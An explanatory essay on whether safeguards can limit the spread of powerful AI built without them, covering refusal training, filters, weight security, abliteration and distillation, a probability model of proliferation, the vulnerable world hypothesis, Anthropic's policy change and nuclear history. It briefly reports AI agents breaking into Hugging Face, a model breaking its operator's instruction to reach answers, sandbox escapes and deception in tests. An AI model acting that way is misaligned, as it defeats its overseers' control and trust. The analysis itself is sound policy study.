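# Can safeguards stop the spread of powerful AI built without them? The argument "what man has done, man may aspire to do"

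## What AI safeguards are and whom they bind

An AI safeguard is a measure that a developer builds into an AI system, or places on access to it, to prevent harmful use or behaviour. For example, a chatbot may refuse to explain how to build a bomb, and a company may ban a customer who keeps asking. Governments and AI companies rely heavily on safeguards to make powerful AI safe. Critics argue that a safeguard binds only the people who use the system that has it, and that somebody will eventually build an equally powerful system without one.

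A 2026 comparison of two AI models by the nonprofit SaferAI illustrates what the critics have in mind. Claude Opus 4.7, from the American company Anthropic, refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused no tasks in hacking or in dual-use biology (work that could serve medicine or weapons). GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind in ability on such tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

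GLM-5.2 did have some safeguards, though. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, gave it thirty hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. It never refused in ten longer tasks that asked for working attacks on known software flaws but stated no bad purpose, CAISI reported in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai's safeguards seem to have detected malicious wording but not stopped the underlying work.

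A missing refusal matters more in some models than in others. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it never managed to run code of its choosing on the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20.

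### Training, weights and access

Claude and GLM are large neural networks, programs that predict what comes next in a text by doing a very long series of multiplications. In training, the developer feeds the network enormous quantities of text while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers in those multiplications to improve the predictions. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. In post-training, the developer then rewards the responses it wants, such as correct code or a refusal. Post-training can also add considerable ability. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that GLM-5.3, its model of August 2026, used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owed every gain to post-training. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, an essay by Keep The Future Human against the present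 race to build human-level AI, describes AI as "grown rather than designed". To run the finished model, an operator loads it onto specialised chips and gives it a text, which the model extends piece by piece. The operator can also make the model an agent by connecting it to tools that let it run commands or send messages.

A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. They are stored as computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, and such models are called closed. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Open release has advantages, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a special task, and rely on it to stay the same. Some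 safety research also needs the weights. The drawback is that a developer cannot take a release back.

CAISI's tests show the difference between having access to a model and possessing it. To test the models of OpenAI and Anthropic, its staff sent requests to cloud services, much as a paying customer would. To test GLM-5.2, they downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and ran them on servers that they controlled. A company that serves a closed model can inspect each request, change the model at any time or close the account. Z.ai had no control over how CAISI used GLM-5.2 once CAISI had the files. Z.ai also sells access to GLM through its own service, where it can add protections, and CAISI cautioned that tests of that service might give different results.

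### Three kinds of safeguard

Some safeguards are part of the model. The most common is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model during post-training for declining harmful requests. This training changes the weights, which are the same in every copy, so it constrains anyone who runs the model as published, including people the developer doesn't know. It also constrains people with good intentions. For example, Opus 4.7 refused requests from SaferAI, which was trying to measure a risk. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call this general problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff": the closer a restriction comes to the underlying capability, the more legitimate work it blocks. However, someone who has the weights and is willing to change them can often undo the refusals with little effort through further training.

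Other safeguards run outside the model, on the servers of the company that operates it. Filters, usually small separate models called classifiers, check the model's inputs and outputs. The company also monitors for suspicious patterns across many requests and can ban accounts in response. It can control who gets an account through identity checks and invitation lists. OpenAI restricts the strongest defensive-security abilities of its model GPT-5.6 to a "trusted access" programme, as SC Media reported in *More Mythos-like models are coming*. Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of flaws in operating systems and browsers. It reserved the model for defensive work by a group of partners that included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

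These surrounding measures constrain only the company's customers. The company can also switch them on and off. CAISI measured the full abilities of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on versions with the outer safeguards disabled, while the public versions kept theirs. A company that controls the servers can also fix flaws. When the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's refusals) in closed models from xAI and Google, the two companies were in a position to patch them. People who run a downloaded model can choose whether to install filters of their own, and the French company Mistral has published a small classifier for such uses.

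The remaining safeguards protect the weights from theft. A developer can limit which employees have access to the files, encrypt them, and cap how much data can leave the servers where they are stored. These measures constrain intruders, foreign intelligence services and disloyal staff. Ordinary customers never notice them, but every filter and identity check depends on them, because a thief who has the weights can run the model elsewhere without those controls. They serve no purpose once a developer has released the weights publicly.

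### Four routes to a system without safeguards

An actor who wants a powerful model without its safeguards can get one in four ways.

- Altering a released model means downloading open weights and changing them until the refusals weaken or vanish. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 by a technique called abliteration, and the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.
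- Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The distiller needs only a customer's access to the stronger model and never touches its weights.
- Stealing weights means copying the files of a closed model without the developer's consent, by a break-in or with an insider's help. The thief gets the whole model and leaves behind the filters and monitoring that ran on the developer's servers.
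- Building independently means training a comparable model with one's own data, chips and staff. The builder takes nothing from the first developer, except perhaps the knowledge that the thing is possible.

In practice these routes overlap. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 through post-training alone, and GLM-5.2's weights were public, so an outside group with enough chips and skill could have attempted something similar. Altering a released model can therefore add dangerous abilities as well as remove refusals, which Anderljung and Hazell counted among their reasons for sometimes withholding weights. Outsiders often cannot tell which route a developer has taken. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation only as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at attacks.

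Each route is subject to different safeguards. A distiller has to use the first company's servers, where monitoring might detect an unusual volume of requests, and a thief has to get past its security. An independent builder faces none of the first company's safeguards. SC Media reported in July 2026 that Anthropic expects many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. Those companies will decide whether their models refuse any requests.

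### Misuse and loss of control

People who worry about "unsafeguarded" AI may mean either of two dangers. One is misuse, in which a person directs a capable system to do harm and the system complies. The other is loss of control, in which a system does things that its makers and operators did not intend and cannot easily stop.

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 for both sorts of weakness. It set the model 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. The model refused none and completed three at least once, which bears on misuse. In separate tests, Irregular forbade the model to output code it had memorised, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Cheating in a test is a long way from escaping human control, but a loss of control would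 also begin with a system not following its operator's clear instruction.

Misusing a model takes more than getting it to comply with a harmful request. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes how the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have had to get victims to visit the page, and Lambert argues that finding a flaw is one of several steps. He had earlier written that an open release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. By the end of October, after a run of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it".

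Developers who use safeguards can also lose control of their models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's models are closed and carry many safeguards. Hugging Face defended itself with help from GLM-5.2, the model that had refused none of SaferAI's requests. Chinese models have had smaller failings, and Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations that documented deception, concealed failures or attempts to get round restrictions. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that there was no evidence that any of the agents had escaped its operators' control. The lack of evidence may reflect where the most capable agents run and who investigates them as much as how carefully the agents were built.

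Refusals, filters and identity checks are mostly directed at misuse. To prevent loss of control, a developer trains the model to follow instructions, monitors what it does, and confines it to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests of its Claude Mythos 5.2, though the figures are the company's own. Preventing misuse can even conflict with keeping a model under control. Keep The Future Human points out that a model which refuses to help with a poison is already disobeying the person who runs it, and would disobey its maker's employees too. Removing the refusals may well make the model more obedient to a criminal.

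The critics' argument applies more strongly to safeguards against misuse than to safeguards against loss of control. A misuser has a motive to remove safeguards because they block what he wants to do. Hardly anybody, whether a criminal gang or Anthropic, wants an agent that ignores its operator. Safeguards against loss of control are more likely to be missing because developers were rushed, did not know about them or found them too expensive. Cheaper and better-known methods could help with that, but they would not stop a person who is determined to do harm.

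### Governing through safeguards

Safeguard-based governance relies on identified developers to test their systems and add safeguards, either because the law requires it or because they have promised to. It grew out of the companies' own practices. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse, then released larger and larger versions until it published the whole model in November. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release was useful, since others could replicate the work very easily, but thought it might set a precedent. According to The Decoder, the industry mostly settled instead on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. Governments have since built on this practice. For example, a voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of cyber risk in certain closed frontier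 models (the most capable models of their time), though it reportedly leaves out open ones.

A policy of this kind assumes that few organisations can build powerful AI, that a government can find them before they release it, that penalties or concern for their reputation can influence them, and that they keep control of what they have built. Z.ai meets some of these conditions. It is easy to find, since it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July the market valued it at about $65 billion. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. But when it judged GLM-5.3 to be unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls and gave selected security partners early access, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights, and everyone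 who downloaded them could decide whether to keep the model's safeguards.

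## The argument and its premises

Even if Z.ai had kept the weights of GLM-5.3 private, its rivals would have known that a company with its resources could build such a model, and any of them could have tried to do the same. The proliferation argument starts from this point and claims that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, others will eventually reproduce it, including people who ignore safety measures. The saying "what man has done, man may aspire to do" is a short version of the argument.

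The saying has no confirmed first use, although one possible source is Jerry Pournelle (1933–2017), an American science-fiction writer who also worked in the US space programme for fifteen years, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Pournelle, Jerry* (2024). The saying's variants differ in strength. "What man has done, man can do" means that people are able to repeat a feat, while "may aspire to do" means only that they can hope to. A line by another science-fiction writer, Robert Heinlein, quoted by the American nuclear laboratory INL, is weaker still because it concerns only whether a thing is possible at all: "Everything is theoretically impossible, until it is done." The proliferation argument requires a stronger premise than any of these, namely that somebody *will* repeat the feat and will do so without safeguards.

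### From a demonstration to a system without safeguards

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A demonstration proves that a capability is feasible.
2. The means of reproducing it become available to more and more actors.
3. At least one of those actors will want the capability without safeguards.
4. A safeguard binds only those who adopt it.
5. Therefore, a version without safeguards will eventually exist.

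In his essay Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre applies a compact version of the argument to open-weight models. He thinks it "virtually guaranteed" that every system with guardrails will have a widely available counterpart without them. His example is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with safeguards, though a base model without any had already leaked. The premises are easy to grant for such a model, since it can be reproduced without safeguards by downloading it and training it further, but they need much more support for a closed model.

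Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow. An actor can have money and a strong desire for a capability and still fail to get it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was rich and wanted biological weapons, but its attempts with botulinum toxin and anthrax failed. So the argument needs a further premise that somebody who wants the capability and has the means will succeed before anyone stops them. This premise, which turns "may aspire" into "will achieve", is a claim about costs, skills and policing that logic alone can't settle.

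The premise about motive also requires that someone who can build or obtain the model wants it without safeguards. Somebody in the world probably wants a model that helps with a cyberattack, but that person may not be able to build or obtain one. If only five companies can, all five may have customers and reputations to protect. However, a developer may leave out the safeguards without malice, simply because its customers dislike refusals.

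Almost by definition, a safeguard binds only those who adopt it. However, a government can make people adopt safeguards they would never have chosen, and the dispute is then about whom the government can compel.

Finally, the conclusion is only that an unsafeguarded version will exist. A disaster would also require that somebody use the system to do harm and that the defences against it fail. Defenders may by then have stronger systems of their own.

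### How soon, and for whom

"Eventually" and "others" can mean very different things, and much of the disagreement about the argument comes from running the meanings together. A person who says that powerful AI will spread may mean any of these:

- Some state will eventually reproduce the capability.
- Many groups will reproduce it within years.
- Anyone will be able to reproduce it within months.

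The claim that some state could eventually build powerful AI without safeguards is hard to deny, because it requires only one rich and determined government and sets no deadline. Rather little follows from it, because other governments might have decades to prepare and would know whom to deter or bargain with. The spread of nuclear weapons to a handful of states supports a claim this strong, but not a stronger one.

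Many groups could succeed within years only if the costs fell far enough for ordinary companies, smaller states or large criminal organisations to afford them. Safeguards at the leading companies would then protect people for a limited time. Anyone could succeed within months only if the capability required no scarce equipment or unusual skill. A safeguard would then be nearly useless as a barrier, though a few months might still give software companies time to fix their worst flaws.

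Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to the others. Anthropic's forecast that many companies will match Mythos within a year is about companies with large budgets, so it gives no reason to think that a lone hacker could train a comparable model. A small group could remove GLM-5.3's refusals, as Anthropic's researchers did, but only because Z.ai had already paid to produce the weights. People who argue for a policy because "it will spread anyway" usually need one of the claims about faster spread, but often they have argued only that some state will eventually build such a model.

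### The arithmetic of "somebody will"

A simple probability model explains why the argument is persuasive when there are many actors. Suppose that N actors could each reproduce a capability without safeguards, that each has the same chance p of doing so in any given year, and that T years pass. One actor fails in one year with probability 1 − p. If the actors' chances are independent, the probability that all of them fail in every year is 1 − p multiplied by itself N × T times. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

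1 − (1 − p)^(N×T).

If twenty actors each have a 5% chance of succeeding per year, then over five years there are 100 actor-years, and the probability that nobody succeeds is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.006. The probability of at least one success is therefore about 99%, even though any particular actor has only about a 23% chance. So one can reasonably judge that each actor will probably fail and still be nearly certain that at least one will succeed.

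If three actors each have a 2% chance of success per year, again over five years, that makes 15 actor-years, and the probability of at least one success is about 26%.

Both cases support the word "eventually", because the probability of at least one success approaches 100% over time if p stays above zero. But the average wait for the first success is about a year and a half with the twenty actors and about seventeen years with the three. The three would need about 76 years to reach a 99% probability.

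Under this formula, restrictions seem to help most when there are few actors. Halving p reduces the five-year probability from 26% to 14% in the case with three actors, but only from 99% to 92% in the case with twenty.

These numbers are illustrations. The probability p combines the chances that an actor tries, that it succeeds, and that it then leaves out the safeguards, and each is hard to estimate. Two of the model's assumptions are also doubtful.

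Independence is the more important assumption. AI developers buy chips from the same few suppliers and read the same papers, so they may well succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a capability depends on an input that none of the twenty actors can get. If it does, they all fail; otherwise, each has a 10% chance of success per year. The average p is still 5%, but the probability that anyone succeeds within five years is about 50% instead of 99%. Adding more actors hardly raises that probability, because they would all face the same obstacle. Anyone who combines many small chances to reach near-certainty is assuming that no such common obstacle exists.

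The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant. It will rise if computing becomes cheaper and methods improve. If the three actors each start at 2% and their chance doubles every year, the probability that at least one succeeds within five years is 88%, compared with 26% at the constant rate. But p could also fall, for instance if a government responds to a failed attempt by cutting off the suppliers. One actor's success can also affect the others' chances. Once a developer publishes its weights, actors who had almost no chance of building the model can download it.

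### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The model includes the number of successes but not their effects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the case in which a single success might be enough to cause a catastrophe. His vulnerable world hypothesis, from a 2019 paper, is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

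*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the three features of that condition in full. First, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when nearly everyone strongly disapproves. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. Third, people and states have a wide range of motives, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", are willing to destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them too. In terms of the probability model, there are many actors, nobody can reduce p to zero, and some actors want the worst outcome.

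Bostrom's best-known illustration is "easy nukes", in which he imagines that physicists in the 1930s or 1940s had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear weapon. He describes terrible consequences and concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity, so energy is not what makes the bomb expensive. Most people cannot get one largely because weapons material such as plutonium is difficult to make and governments control its distribution. This matters to the proliferation argument because the means of reproducing a capability can be scarce through a lucky accident of physics, which another technology might not share.

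Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and there are several objections to it. An alternative is what Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, that people are extremely unlikely ever to attain such capabilities, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are now. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range and considers the question open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

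A more specific objection is that if a trivially easy means of destruction existed, it would already have come about by chance, and we would not be here. Nielsen replies that chance events cover only a tiny part of what is possible, whereas people who understand the science can search in a particular direction. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, but anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the sands, which would keep burning on the oxygen in the carbon dioxide. The inhabitants would have had no reason to suspect the danger until shortly before it became real.

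Whether a discovery is disastrous also depends on the state of the world when it arrives. A pathogen that could cause a pandemic in one population may do little in another whose immune systems can make the right antibodies. Nielsen made this point to correct his earlier view that physics and the level of technology determined the danger. The point weakens any claim that a given capability must end in disaster, because people can change the conditions that make it dangerous.

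The remaining objection is that a government powerful enough to end the semi-anarchic condition might itself be the catastrophe. Ending that condition would require far more effective policing, surveillance and global governance than any society now has. Nielsen wants a solution that keeps most of the benefits of liberal institutions, but he admits that he struggles to design one.

Bostrom's hypothesis is not a prediction of doom, because it contains the word "unless". He also accepts that every technology that can be developed might be, but he still thinks the order matters. For example, people are safer if a means of detecting disease outbreaks arrives before a new way of making pathogens. He calls the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones differential technological development.

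### Five policies from the same premises

People who accept that powerful AI will spread draw incompatible conclusions about what to do. Some would release models openly, some would race to stay ahead, and others would deny access to the inputs, prepare society for the spread, or not build the most powerful systems at all. Each policy also depends on a belief outside the argument's premises, usually about how fast the capability will spread or who can be stopped.

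The case for open release is that if bad actors will get a capability anyway, restricting it mainly handicaps honest users and defenders. This inference is reasonable if anyone could reproduce the capability within months. If reproduction would take ten years, releasing the weights today gives bad actors the capability ten years sooner. Keep The Future Human dismisses open release of very powerful systems as an even worse plan than relying on safeguards.

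Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues for racing ahead. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty was ratified, and four more have acquired them since, so on this view a treaty will not restrain AI either. Chinese hackers have already used an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. The article concludes that a country that pauses would be disarming unilaterally, and that America should keep its lead in finding and fixing vulnerabilities. But it also credits American power, above all promises of protection, with persuading most US allies not to build nuclear weapons. If so, governments did slow the spread by means other than the treaty itself, and the example supports trying to limit proliferation as much as it supports racing.

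The case for racing also has a difficulty, because if every demonstrated capability gets reproduced, the winner's will be too. Aguirre makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means highly autonomous AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. In his analysis, a race towards AGI can end by agreement or outside force, by one party winning and then stopping the others, by the racers destroying one another's capacity to continue, or by several of them reaching superintelligence at about the same time. A party that gets there first must still stop the others, who would have strong reason to attack before that happened.

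People who want to deny access to powerful AI think that some necessary input, such as advanced chips, can remain scarce. Others want to prepare society for its spread, which they think cannot be prevented but will be slow enough for people to build defences. The two policies are compatible, since keeping a capability scarce for longer gives people more time to prepare.

Aguirre concludes that nobody should build AGI under present conditions. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposes indefinite hard limits on the total computation used to train a neural network and on the speed at which it runs. He argues that AI that outperforms human experts at nearly everything may be only a few years away, that it would disrupt society faster than people could adapt, and that it could improve itself until nobody controlled it. He also argues that less powerful systems can deliver nearly all the benefits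 people want, and that humanity can pursue any remaining benefits later, deliberately and together.

Aguirre also thinks safeguards would fail even if nobody ever copied or altered a model, because refusing to help build bombs does not prevent mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Those harms would come from customers using the systems in permitted and profitable ways.

Aguirre answers the objection that somebody will build it anyway by arguing that humanity has already declined to develop several technologies, including human cloning, germ-line engineering (heritable changes to human genes) and advanced bioweapons. These examples do count against inevitability, but the evidence from germ-line engineering is mixed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited. One person had done what others declined to do, as the proliferation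 argument predicts, but gene-edited babies did not become common, which is what matters for most purposes. The larger doubt is whether AI resembles these cases. Human cloning was never going to make anybody much money, whereas Aguirre himself describes very strong financial and competitive pressure to develop AI. A decision not to build also binds only those who make it, so his policy needs enforcement against everyone else. He accepts that this would take difficult global coordination, but argues that it is more feasible than it seems.

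### Anthropic's reasoning about its rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic applied this kind of reasoning to its own conduct. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework in place since 2023, paired dangerous levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. Anthropic had described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied the company would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

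Williams and Freund, in an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that even the original pledge had an exception for an "extreme emergency" in which a clearly bad actor was scaling recklessly. The second version broadened the exception. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to regulate.

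The rewrite made competition central. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which the overall risk depends on all developers, so one company's restraint may not reduce it. If a careful developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It kept its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, but moved more demanding measures, such as security against theft by well-resourced attackers, into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it would not commit to alone.

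Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the second, all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, and Anthropic will hold back until it at least matches them. The policy does not require a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and when critics of safeguards would expect it to achieve least. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

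There were other reasons for the change besides competition. Anthropic (2026) also reported that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards envisaged for later models, since the security researchers at RAND judged that protection against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Still, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

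Unlike the proliferation argument, Anthropic's argument concerns rivals already at the frontier rather than people who copy a capability later. It therefore needs an additional claim, that a pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe, not merely fail to make it safer. That claim depends on three questions on which Anthropic is not a neutral judge: how much its safety research is worth, how far its progress spurs its rivals on, and whether a pause would move governments to act.

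Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real and that it is better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise nobody will honour. They welcomed the new requirement to publish an assessment of overall risk every three to six months. But they expect the policy change as a whole to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted others to address the problem Anthropic describes. They add that if regulation is the way out of a collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has.

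The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the pledge in practice. But he argued that people had relied on the earlier promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. In a second post, he described the new version as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

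The criticism about trust shows a weakness in reasoning from what rivals will do. The probability model treats p as a fact about other people, but a leading developer's own behaviour partly determines it. If Anthropic concludes that restraint is futile and relaxes, its competitors have one more reason to conclude the same. Each company may be correct that the others will not hold back while also helping to make that true.

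Anthropic's chief executive has since put more weight on developers' choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that, with a sizable number of actors able to build powerful AI, *how* they build it "matters enormously", because their safeguards determine whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This is true of each system separately, but it does not address what happens when one of them chooses badly. Amodei also proposes principles for legislation, which could bind developers who would not choose safeguards voluntarily.

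## Whether showing that something can be done gives it away

The proliferation argument begins with a demonstration, so its strength depends partly on how much people can learn from only hearing about it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought they could learn a great deal. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised in 1954), he wrote that the existence of atomic explosives is "the largest single item of information which we can make public" about them.

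Wiener compared scientists to codebreakers. People who send coded messages sometimes mix in meaningless strings to waste a codebreaker's time, so the most important thing a codebreaker can know is that a message isn't gibberish. Similarly, a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". Wiener gave no evidence for the figure and almost certainly didn't mean it as a measurement. He concluded that the one secret the United States might have kept was that the bomb was possible, and that once this was out, scientists could repeat the work in "merely a few years anywhere in the world".

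This forecast was based on the able scientists and well-equipped laboratories that many countries already had. But a bomb also required an industry to produce the uranium or plutonium.

### What the Smyth Report gave away

In August 1945, just after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, President Truman approved the release of an official history by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth that outlined how the United States had made the bomb. Officials who wanted to inform the public supported publication. So did security officials, who reasoned that too many people knew parts of the story for complete silence to last, and that an official account would limit what anyone else could reveal.

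Many scientists who had worked on the bomb argued at the time that there was no lasting secret to keep. Smyth agreed, and explained why in 1962 in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*. Before the American project got under way in 1940, physicists around the world knew that neutrons could split uranium, that this released enormous energy, and that a chain reaction might follow. They did not know whether anyone could turn this into a practical weapon. Hiroshima showed that it could be done, and Smyth called this "the great disclosure". After that, he argued, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually make a bomb.

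Smyth's report described the project's general methods but left out many manufacturing secrets, including an effect that had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors from working. He doubted that publications or spying had helped other countries much, compared with knowing the basic physics and being certain of success. More secrecy might have delayed them by a few months, or even a year or two. He also pointed out that the United States never officially released any information on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union quickly built one.

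Smyth was defending his own report, and he wrote long after the Soviet Union had caught up. A year or two might have seemed more valuable in 1945. His claim also covers only great industrial countries, not small groups.

### Why certainty is worth something

A demonstration helps imitators by changing the odds on which they decide whether to try. Suppose a government would gain a value V from a weapon and would have to spend C on the attempt. Let q be the probability that anybody could build the weapon at all, and let s be the probability that this government's own people would succeed if it were possible. On average, the attempt is worth its cost if

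q × s × V > C.

For example, suppose V is ten times C, the government's scientists have a 50% chance of building the weapon if it is possible, and experts put the chance that it is possible, q, at only 10%. The expected gain is then half the cost, so a cautious government will decline. If another country tests such a weapon, q rises to 1 and the expected gain rises to five times the cost. The project is now easy to justify, even though the government's scientists are no more skilled than before.

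Wartime governments hesitated in roughly this way. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), the historian Michael Aaron Dennis describes how the American armed services at first took little interest in an atomic weapon. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, went through three scientific committees before one told him explicitly that a bomb was feasible within a reasonable time. He waited for that answer before asking President Roosevelt to approve a full-scale effort to find out whether it was right. Germany decided against a comparable project at about the same time. The Soviet Union did only modest research until August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb a top priority. He was responding to a new threat as well as to proof that a bomb could be built, so the proof alone does not explain his decision.

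A demonstration can also reduce the cost C by showing which approaches work. The Americans developed two bomb materials and two kinds of design in parallel because they could not tell which would work. Once the world knew that both materials had worked, the Soviet programme could safely concentrate on plutonium and leave uranium for later.

However, a demonstration removes only the risk that the task is impossible. Imitators may still fail, because they need materials, money and enough skilled people, and news of someone else's success doesn't provide these.

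### What the later bomb programmes still had to learn

Some of the missing skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and personal contact and cannot fully write down. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how, and they teach their children by showing them and letting them practise. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), argues that building a nuclear weapon also depends on tacit knowledge. It draws on the history of the first American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories, and a comparison of national programmes.

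Physicists badly underestimated the work needed at Los Alamos. One of them, Eugene Wigner, warned a friend against joining because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy once the materials were available. The first plan provided for 18 senior scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical engineering, such as casting and machining unfamiliar materials, for which the theory gave little guidance.

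If most of the difficulty had been in finding out that a bomb was possible, later programmes should have been quicker. The dates in this table come from a revised version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years taken | First hydrogen-bomb test | Years since first atomic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 1952 | 7 |
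| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 1967 | 3 |

No later programme built an atomic bomb as quickly as the United States had. Hydrogen bombs fit Wiener's claim better. American scientists seriously doubted whether their early designs could work, which slowed them down. Three of the four later countries moved from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge matters more for building an atomic bomb than for moving from there to a hydrogen bomb.

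The table doesn't show that knowing a bomb could be built was worthless. The later programmes differed from the American one in money, urgency and equipment, and most of them had to build an industry from scratch to produce the uranium or plutonium. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors peaked at 45,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the dates don't separate the time each country spent on materials from the time it spent on design. A fairer test would be how long the Soviet Union would have taken if nobody had ever exploded a bomb, but there is no such case to study. It might not have begun a full programme for years.

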